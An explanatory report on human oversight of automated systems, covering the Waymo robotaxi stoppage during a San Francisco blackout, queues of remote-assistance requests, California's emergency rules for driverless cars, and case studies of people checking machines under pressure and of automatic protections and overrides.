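The hotline failed at about the same time. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to it. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above the daily average, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The overload therefore slowed help for the cars and made it harder for the city to report the ones that needed it most urgently.

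The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. First responders moved stranded cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two.

The comparison of 42 with six is rough. It uses a single ordinary Saturday, and the SFMTA concedes the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. People stuck in traffic may also be quicker than usual to complain about a robotaxi. But city staff were too busy to record everything they saw, and the SFMTA believes its records leave out many incidents. The documented delays to the ambulance and the fire crews are stronger evidence than the total.

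### Why did the requests pile up?

Suppose that remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and that 10 a minute arrive on an ordinary day. Hardly any car waits long. If a blackout raises arrivals to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and the next car must wait for 300 answers at 20 a minute, which takes 15 minutes. In general, if *a* requests arrive and the staff can answer *c* in each minute, then after *t* minutes of overload

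*backlog = (a − c) × t*

*wait for the next car = backlog / c*

These figures are illustrative. Waymo has not published its own, and at the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The table shows how sensitive the wait is to small changes:

| Situation | Arrivals per minute | Answers per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
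| Ordinary day | 10 | 20 | almost none | almost none |
| Blackout | 30 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, a quarter more staff | 30 | 25 | 150 | 6 minutes |
| Blackout, each answer takes twice as long | 30 | 10 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| Blackout, half the requests avoided | 15 | 20 | almost none | almost none |

Increasing staff by a quarter cuts the wait by more than half, but the queue still grows for as long as the blackout lasts. Halving the number of requests eliminates the queue. If the assistants take longer to answer each request because the streets are in chaos, the wait quadruples.

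A backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fell back to 10 a minute, the staff would need another half hour to clear the 300 waiting requests. This may partly explain why most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The time it took to fetch cars through congested streets would have had the same effect.

Delays in a real fleet could be shorter or longer than this calculation suggests. If each car can have only one request open at a time, 829 cars cannot produce a queue of more than 829. But robotaxis can block one another. The legal scholar Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then waste effort on cars that are still blocked. Before Waymo had given its explanation, Smith suspected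 that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate and could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a form of triage.

The requests were also not independent, which is a deeper problem. On an ordinary day one car meets a double-parked lorry and another meets roadworks, and across a large fleet these events average out, so a manager can staff for the average plus a margin. But a substation fire makes hundreds of cars send the same request within a short time. As the fleet grows, the ordinary load becomes easier to predict while the possible surge gets bigger. A company that judges its staffing by ordinary days could therefore grow more confident as its cars become more exposed to a surge.

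### Was each confirmation worth waiting for?

Under the value-of-a-check formula, it is reasonable for a car to ask a human about a lone dark signal, because the car may have misread it and a short delay does little harm. During a blackout, all the neighbouring signals are dark too, so a misreading is less likely, and delays do more harm. For confirming that a signal had failed, each request was therefore probably least useful when cars were making the most requests.

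But the assistant also verifies that it is safe to proceed, and a blackout may make crossing more dangerous, as impatient drivers and pedestrians sort out the right of way for themselves. An assistant can make mistakes about this too. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a second-hand report, mentions a case in which a remote operator told a robotaxi to drive past a school bus that had its warning lights flashing.

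Giving the assistant a limited time to veto the crossing, as at level 6 of the scale, would have kept the cars moving. But with a 15-minute queue, a 30-second veto period would expire before anyone had looked at the request, so the check would almost never take place even though it was still in the software.

A better place to wait would also have helped. Smith has campaigned for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the engineers' term for the state in which an automated car should come to rest when it cannot go on. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classified as level 4, the industry's category for automated cars that need no human fallback. A car can wait at the kerb for an hour without much harm, but stopping in an intersection is not safe.

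### Fewer requests, or better plans?

Waymo's main remedy is to mark a region on its system as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as expected and send fewer confirmation requests. In effect, a person confirms the outage once for the whole area instead of at every intersection. A wrong or outdated mark could give false information to every car that relies on it, so marking a region deserves more care than any single confirmation it replaces.

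The company has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. On 20 December, the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge began. In the illustrative queue, a company that stopped the surge after ten minutes would have 100 requests to clear instead of 550.

Waymo told the commission that the rule-making did not need to address the blackout. The city disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would draw up the plans in consultation with local agencies and test them in exercises, on the road if necessary. The city also wanted the number, duration and location of stops, which Waymo still treats as confidential in its regular reports.

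The city argues that the next emergency may be an earthquake rather than a blackout. It expects a major one at some point, with gas fires and damaged roads, and wants companies to be able to clear their cars from evacuation routes. Marking a region for dark traffic signals would do little about a collapsed overpass. The city can also point to an earlier failure of Waymo's hotline. On the afternoon of 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message, and the hotline failed again six months later.

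Waymo's remedy directly removes the cause of the December backlog, and the company was using it by the end of January. Nobody has shown that drills would have prevented the backlog, but an exercise to estimate how many requests the fleet would send if a third of the city's lights failed could have exposed the shortage with simple arithmetic. Drills can complement Waymo's remedy by preparing people for the checks that remain once the unnecessary ones are removed.

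### What do California's rules require?

When the blackout happened, California had already passed a law on driverless cars in emergencies, but its main provisions had not taken effect. Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in 2024, allowed officials from 1 July 2026 to order driverless cars out of an area (CalMatters). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists their emergency provisions as in force since 1 July.

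The companies must now do the following:

- answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link in the car;
- give the person who answers the power to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it;
- direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message;
- give police and firefighters access to the manual override in cars that have one, and train them to use it.

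The regulations also require companies to report when their cars become immobilised, and they let the department restrict the size of a fleet or where it may drive. If the 30-second rule had applied and Waymo had met it, a dispatcher would not have spent 53 minutes on one call. The statute's two-minute deadline covers only the company's instruction to the fleet, not the cars' departure, so a car that is boxed in or still waiting for a confirmation may receive the instruction and stay put.

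Another gap is that the current statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, sets deadlines for answering officials but not for answering the cars' confirmation requests. It would have addressed the dispatchers' queue in December but not the queue of requests from the cars. Existing law also does not require companies to send anyone to the scene, which Conklin (2026) complained about on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*.

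Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is meant to close both gaps from 1 July 2028. Companies will need enough staff to respond immediately to every request for remote help, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their own hazard analysis. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), they must also send technicians to incidents and, in a fleet-wide failure, immediately tell the local authorities where their cars are.

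The law adds penalties for cars that block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The maximum is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A car that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes would fall below the 30-minute threshold, though it might do more damage than one that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

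An earlier draft of the bill required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often the cars ask for help. That is a good objection on an ordinary day, when most of those workers would be idle. In an emergency, though, the usual rate of requests is misleading. With one worker for three cars, a car would never have more than two others ahead of it, however many asked at once. The ratio would require about 276 workers for the 829 cars in the blackout area alone. Blasting News reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in the entire company. The official digest of the signed law mentions no such ratio and leaves companies to work out what an immediate response requires.

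California has therefore given outsiders more power to stop or redirect driverless cars, while Waymo's cars now ask for permission less often at traffic lights that have lost power. The changes fit together fairly well, because remote staff with fewer requests to approve are freer to answer the fire department.

### Have other fleets stopped since?

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving the fireworks in San Francisco stopped traffic near the Presidio. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of power and had to be towed. The registry attributes the stoppage to congestion and does not mention a backlog of confirmations. The stoppage supports the city's argument more than Waymo's, because a blackout marker could not have prevented it. The fireworks were scheduled, unlike a substation fire, so Waymo could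 have planned for the crowds.

A larger stoppage had occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, halted because of what the police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told help was coming, and eventually got out alone.

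Other passengers did not dare to open the door. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people trapped for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles that had run into the stationary cars.

The cause remains uncertain. 凤凰网's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. By September the service had partly returned to some outlying districts, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not published the cause or the changes it had made.

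If the commentary is right, the cars in Wuhan could not reach any assistants, whereas San Francisco had too few assistants to answer. In the queue formula, this means *c* falls to zero and the wait has no end. Extra assistants would not have helped, because the cars needed a way to get off the ring road by themselves.

China's regulators seem to have drawn that conclusion. The same commentary describes a draft compulsory national standard, completed in June 2026, that requires a driving system to respond reasonably with its own equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. California's new law relies more on the people assisting remotely. It requires an immediate response, except when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts the cars off, which a major earthquake could easily cause.

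## How well do people check machines under emergency pressure?

From July 2028, robotaxi companies in California will have to respond immediately to every request for remote help. A quick response is little use if the responder has misread the situation or simply agrees with the machine. In the value-of-a-check formula, *d* is the chance that a check catches a wrong action. The worked cases use an assumed drop in *d* from 0.8 to 0.5 in an emergency. Several things can lower *d*, and most of them begin long before the emergency.

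### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can leave people least able to help when they are most needed. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An unpractised operator overshoots and has to correct repeatedly, instead of bringing the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone who has only watched for years may have lost this skill, and will then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The process is probably misbehaving when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

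An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm must also decide with very little information. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm lacks that preparation. Automation can delay the operator's response, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault may hide it until it is beyond control.

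Watching more closely isn't a realistic remedy. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Even an alert operator cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time if the computer works faster and considers more variables. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it.

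Bainbridge bases her paper's argument on other people's studies. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it. The problem is worst with reliable automation, so she concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Does pressure make people trust the machine more?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Its example of omission is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored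 several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

The evidence is mixed on whether people make more of these errors when time is short. Kahn and her colleagues say that time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias worse or better. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Pressure may therefore lead people to reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. In the formula, the chance of wrongly blocking a sound action, *f*, can rise while *d* falls.

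Checking also takes effort that the operator may need for other tasks. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, a system performed worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

### Seven seconds to save a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI narrows the overseer's choices. They analysed results from 274 people recruited online, who needed no experience with drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. About 30 seconds into each video, a sound announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

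A simulated AI let one group choose from all six actions and limited the other groups to four, two or one by greying out the rest. It always left the correct action available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

The people with one option were faster and more accurate than everyone else, unsurprisingly, since they could go wrong only by rejecting the right answer or running out of time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. This is more surprising because, if each situation had one correct action, random guessing would succeed half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. But the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people could perhaps already rule those out themselves. The researchers may also have missed a smaller effect, because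 they chose a sample size suited to detecting medium-sized ones.

The one-option condition closely resembles a confirmation request. Participants in that condition refused in 22 of about 700 decisions, or roughly 3%. The experiment cannot show how often they would have caught a bad proposal, because refusing a bad proposal would not have saved the drone either. It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because everyone had the same seven-second limit.

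After the final crash, people who had been given one option felt less morally responsible than the others. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing this sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But accuracy improved only when no meaningful choice remained, so they question whether such designs should require a human at all.

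The participants were mostly inexperienced, and no real drone was at risk, so professionals might behave differently. Even so, the results give reason not to count a one-button approval as a strong check. The person who presses the button may add little to the decision and may not feel responsible for it.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

An explosion and fires struck the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes in the control room. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The screens gave no overview of the process, and there were so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

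Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. The queue formula from the San Francisco blackout applies here too. In an invented example, an operator needs ten seconds for each alarm and so can handle six a minute. If 20 a minute arrive, 140 are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait about 23 minutes. Real operators don't take alarms strictly in order. They have to skip some, and in a flood it is hard to know which are safe to skip.

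Asking the operators to approve more of the controller's actions would have added to this load. It might not have exposed the faulty valve either, because the screen showed it as open. But it might have helped to give someone who was not dealing with the alarms the single task of deciding whether the unit should still be running. Since the staff had time to try to keep it going, they presumably had time to stop it.

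The lessons drawn by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, mostly concern work done in advance. It recommends limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and writing down the response each one requires. It also recommends a formal hazard analysis of every change to a plant, including emergency changes. At Milford Haven, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. As at Louisville, people checking during the design work would have had far more time than anyone checking on the day.

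### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a presentation by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, traces the start of the sequence to ice crystals that blocked the aircraft's speed probes. The measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were in charge.

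The investigators' full report gives the times from which this table is calculated:

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 45 | The other co-pilot begins calling the captain |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 92 | The other co-pilot takes control, but loses it almost at once |
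| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The recording ends |

A pilot took the controls almost immediately, but the crew had much more difficulty understanding the situation. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to BEA, the left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. By the time the reading was correct again, the aircraft had lost about 50 knots. The crew never connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for dealing with it.

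The warnings were confusing as well. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the measured speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still falling steeply. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who relied on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

This fits Bainbridge's account of a late takeover better than it fits automation bias, since the autopilot had stopped controlling the aircraft and the pilots did not follow the stall warning. Kahn and her colleagues mention concern that automation had eroded pilots' manual skills, but one accident cannot show whether this crew would have coped better with more practice.

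The monitoring co-pilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told his colleague, who was flying, to descend. The colleague lowered the nose for a while, then raised it again. The monitoring co-pilot eventually took control without announcing it, and his colleague took it back, also without announcing it. The captain could have been a third checker, but he arrived 52 seconds after he was first called. A clear way for the monitoring co-pilot to take control and keep it would probably have helped more than another observer. He would have had to use it within about the first 46 seconds to prevent the stall.

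### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. A psychologist with long experience of the system, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), calls this "very much an operator-in-the-loop system". In automatic mode, Patriot fires by itself unless a person stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units fired on two allied aircraft misclassified as missiles, killing three crew members. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Requiring human approval before firing therefore did not prevent those attacks.

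Errors were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. An official review by the Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, amid some 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. Even if the system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile warnings alongside nine real ones, so roughly three warnings in ten would be false. In reality, two of the 11 engagements were wrong, an error rate of 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

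The operators' training didn't prepare them for this. The board found that the Army had trained them to trust the software and used a largely automatic procedure, which would suit a heavy missile attack. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, although narrow training caused it as much as the automation did.

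Patriot operators have very little time to check an apparent ballistic missile before firing. The crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with no damage or loss of life, and a slow check on every launch might have let one through. The crews also had little information to check against. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. Another operator looking at the same screen would probably have seen the same false missile.

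More checking would have helped if it had brought in different information, such as tracks from other radars. The board recommended better links between systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over major actions. The corridors have an advantage when time is short, because planners agree on them before the aircraft take off.

Less trust in the machine might have saved the aircraft in Iraq, but crews can also trust a machine too little. The US Navy trains the crews of Aegis, a similar defensive system, to rely on their own judgement, and several sailors take part in identifying a target. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and her colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending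 military one. Trusting Aegis more might have saved the airliner.

### When can a plant rely on a human response?

Safety engineers may count an operator's response as a protection, or "credit" it, only if the operator has enough time to complete it. Under alarm-management standards, each alarm should likewise require a response and leave the operator enough time to make it. The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets criteria for the time operators need for safety-related actions.

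In an invented example, a fault will rupture a vessel after 20 minutes unless the operator opens a valve. The alarm sounds after 3 minutes, and the operator takes 1 minute to notice it, 6 to find the cause and 2 to open the valve. The pressure then takes 4 minutes to fall to a safe level, which brings the total to 16 minutes and leaves a margin of 4. If a flood of alarms doubles the time needed to find the cause, the total becomes 22 minutes and the vessel ruptures before the pressure is safe. The engineers then cannot count the operator's response as a safeguard, so they need an earlier alarm, a simpler task or automatic protection.

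The time spent finding the cause is the hardest to predict. Engineers can time operators on a simulator, but only with faults that somebody has thought of. A new fault may take much longer to diagnose, as it did for the Louisville crew.

Bainbridge's rougher guide is to use an automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Otherwise, people can shut the process down themselves if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If the failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the harm would be unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. Between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. If there are still too many actions for the time available, the machine should carry out some of them.

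### Do training, displays and a second person help?

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommends teaching general strategies for handling them.

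But training has not always been enough. Both co-pilots of flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the crash. A fault is easier to recognise in a planned exercise than without warning at night over an ocean. In 2010, seven years after the shootings, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found that the Patriot system was too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

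Better displays can help, as the direct "Go" or "Abort" message did in Inagaki's take-off experiments. But a direct instruction gives the pilot less reason to consider whether it is wrong. Bainbridge also worries that people may learn little about a process if the display does all the interpreting.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) recommend that military operators actively consent to the machine's decisions, except when there is almost no time. They also recommend that the display make operators question the machine's plan and consider alternatives. Cowen and Williams are consultants writing an opinion essay, and they do not test the proposal. The Patriot operators who confirmed a false target had also consented, so any benefit would have to come from the questioning. Questioning takes time, which limits its use in a fast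 emergency.

Leaving the automation on can also help. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse that Bainbridge cites, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency planned more deeply when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they were free to think. In bad weather or other abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, they planned less with it on, perhaps because the autopilot was already handling the problem. A supervisor diagnosing a complicated fault may therefore do better if the machine continues the routine work, unless the fault has disabled it, as happened on flight 447.

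A second checker helps more when the two people make independent mistakes. If each independently misses half of the wrong actions, together they miss a quarter. If both rely on the same faulty display, they may still miss half. The second person can also block sound actions, which matters more in an emergency.

Adding a second checker can add little value in an emergency. With the emergency figures from the earlier worked cases, one checker with *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 was worth 5 units before subtracting losses from delay. With two independent checkers, either of whom can block the action, *d* rises to 0.75 but *f* rises to 0.19, so the check is worth 0.05 × 0.75 × 400 − 0.19 × 50 = 5.5 units. If each second of delay loses one unit, the extra half unit justifies a second checker only if the second check adds less than half a second.

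In the case with higher risk but ample time, the same calculation gives a gain of about 3.1 units. Blocking a sound action does little harm there. If a 30-second check again reduces the gain by 0.3 units, and the reduction grows in proportion to the delay, the second checker would have just over five minutes before the gain fell to zero.

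## When should automatic protection act without permission, and who may switch it off?

A protective action, such as shutting down a reactor, is designed in advance to move a system towards a safer state. Engineers normally let automatic protection take such actions without permission, which avoids relying on a hurried checker. Switching off, blocking or bypassing the protection is an override. One proposed rule is that protective actions should need no permission, but overrides should need more checking than usual.

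The value-of-a-check formula shows why the rule is appealing. Suppose one automatic shutdown in twenty is unnecessary and wastes 10 units of production, and each second of delay loses one unit. Even a perfect checker would save an average of only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units per shutdown, so the check would have to finish within half a second to be worthwhile. Checking overrides is easier to justify, because a wrong override can destroy the whole plant and many overrides, such as those for maintenance, can wait for a second opinion.

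### How does protection act without asking?

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, such as too much power, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods fall in, which is called a reactor trip. The rods also fall if the magnets lose electricity for any other reason. They absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat by radioactive decay, so other systems have to keep cooling it.

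A safety shutdown in a chemical plant works similarly. When the protection system's sensors detect a dangerous value, its computer closes a valve to stop the flow of fuel or ingredients. Engineers often use a valve that compressed air holds open against a spring, so the spring closes it if the air supply fails.

A power grid can't simply stop, so its protection disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. North American generators turn at speeds that produce 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers draw more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. At first the frequency falls at roughly

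*rate of fall = 60 × shortage / 2H*

Here the shortage is a fraction of the total load, and *H* is the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that load. With a 10% shortage and an *H* of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 60 × 0.1 / 8 = 0.75 Hz each second. At that rate it would reach 59.3 Hz in less than a second, but reserve power usually slows the fall.

In 2021, automatic relays in Texas were set to disconnect 5% of the load when grid frequency fell to 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and another 10% at 58.5 Hz. If this required approval, generators might be disconnected automatically to prevent damage during the delay, which would increase the shortage.

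### Auto GCAS, step by step

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Air Force Magazine attributed 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, often after the pilot had become disoriented or lost consciousness. The Air Force had already put six warning systems on the F-16 without reducing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and other pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

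The magazine and a set of flight-test slides by NASA's project manager, Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe how the automatic system works:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on the map.
2. The computer scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest point at each distance.
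3. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at once, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb.
4. By comparing this path with the profile, it works out the available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery can wait. Arrow shapes converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
5. When between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain, the computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
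6. It then returns control to the pilot.

The trigger depends on time to impact because a fixed height would be too late in a steep, fast dive and too early in a shallow one. In tests, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from hitting the ground, so a pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will almost always pull up before the computer has to. In effect, pilots can veto the computer until the last moment, and it acts when they probably no longer can.

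Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to the software, the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that it is making things safer. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes, because pilots who experienced needless pull-ups would stop trusting it and might switch it off.

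According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the test team first let pilots override an automatic recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority. The team reversed that decision after testing showed that even a slight stick movement in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum height. Moving the stick in the right direction can help, though. The first pilot the system saved also pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and recovered higher than the computer would have managed alone. Pilots can still disable the system if they need to.

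### How many aircraft has it saved?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16 and was announcing a sale of the system, but its figures are close to the laboratory's.

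Any count of saves depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. EurAsian Times describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In two other accounts, from 2020, pilots who had passed out came round during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it, the Safety Center told Popular Science. Their help is little reason to doubt that the system saved them, since they could not have started the recovery while unconscious.

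The tallies leave out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. But six systems that could only warn the pilot had made no measurable difference, so even a dozen saves is good evidence for letting the computer act. The armed forces seem to agree. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to two types of jet.

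### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a protection that was working. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* explains that a relief valve opened correctly when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open and let water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

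Emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. It was high, and they had been trained not to let the system fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

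This supports the half of the rule that lets protection act by itself. It is less clear that an extra check on the override would have helped. Supervisors and engineers also had trouble understanding what was happening, and there were significant delays even after they took charge. More than 100 alarms had gone off, and no one could suppress the unimportant ones. A supervisor asked to approve the reduced flow would have seen the same rising level and the same misleading light.

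The people who could have caught the mistake worked outside the plant. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also cut back the emergency water while a relief valve was stuck open. The incident caused no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer later warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns. Nobody passed the warnings on to the plants. For reasons like these, the Kemeny Commission refused to call operator error the fundamental cause.

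Requiring a measurement first was a better check on this override. Within days of the accident, the regulator told plants with similar reactors to keep the pumps running until the cooling water was well below its boiling point, among other conditions. Operators can check the temperature and pressure in seconds, and unlike the water level, these readings would have shown that the reactor was losing coolant. The regulator later also required a technical adviser on each shift.

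### Had someone disabled the protections at Chernobyl?

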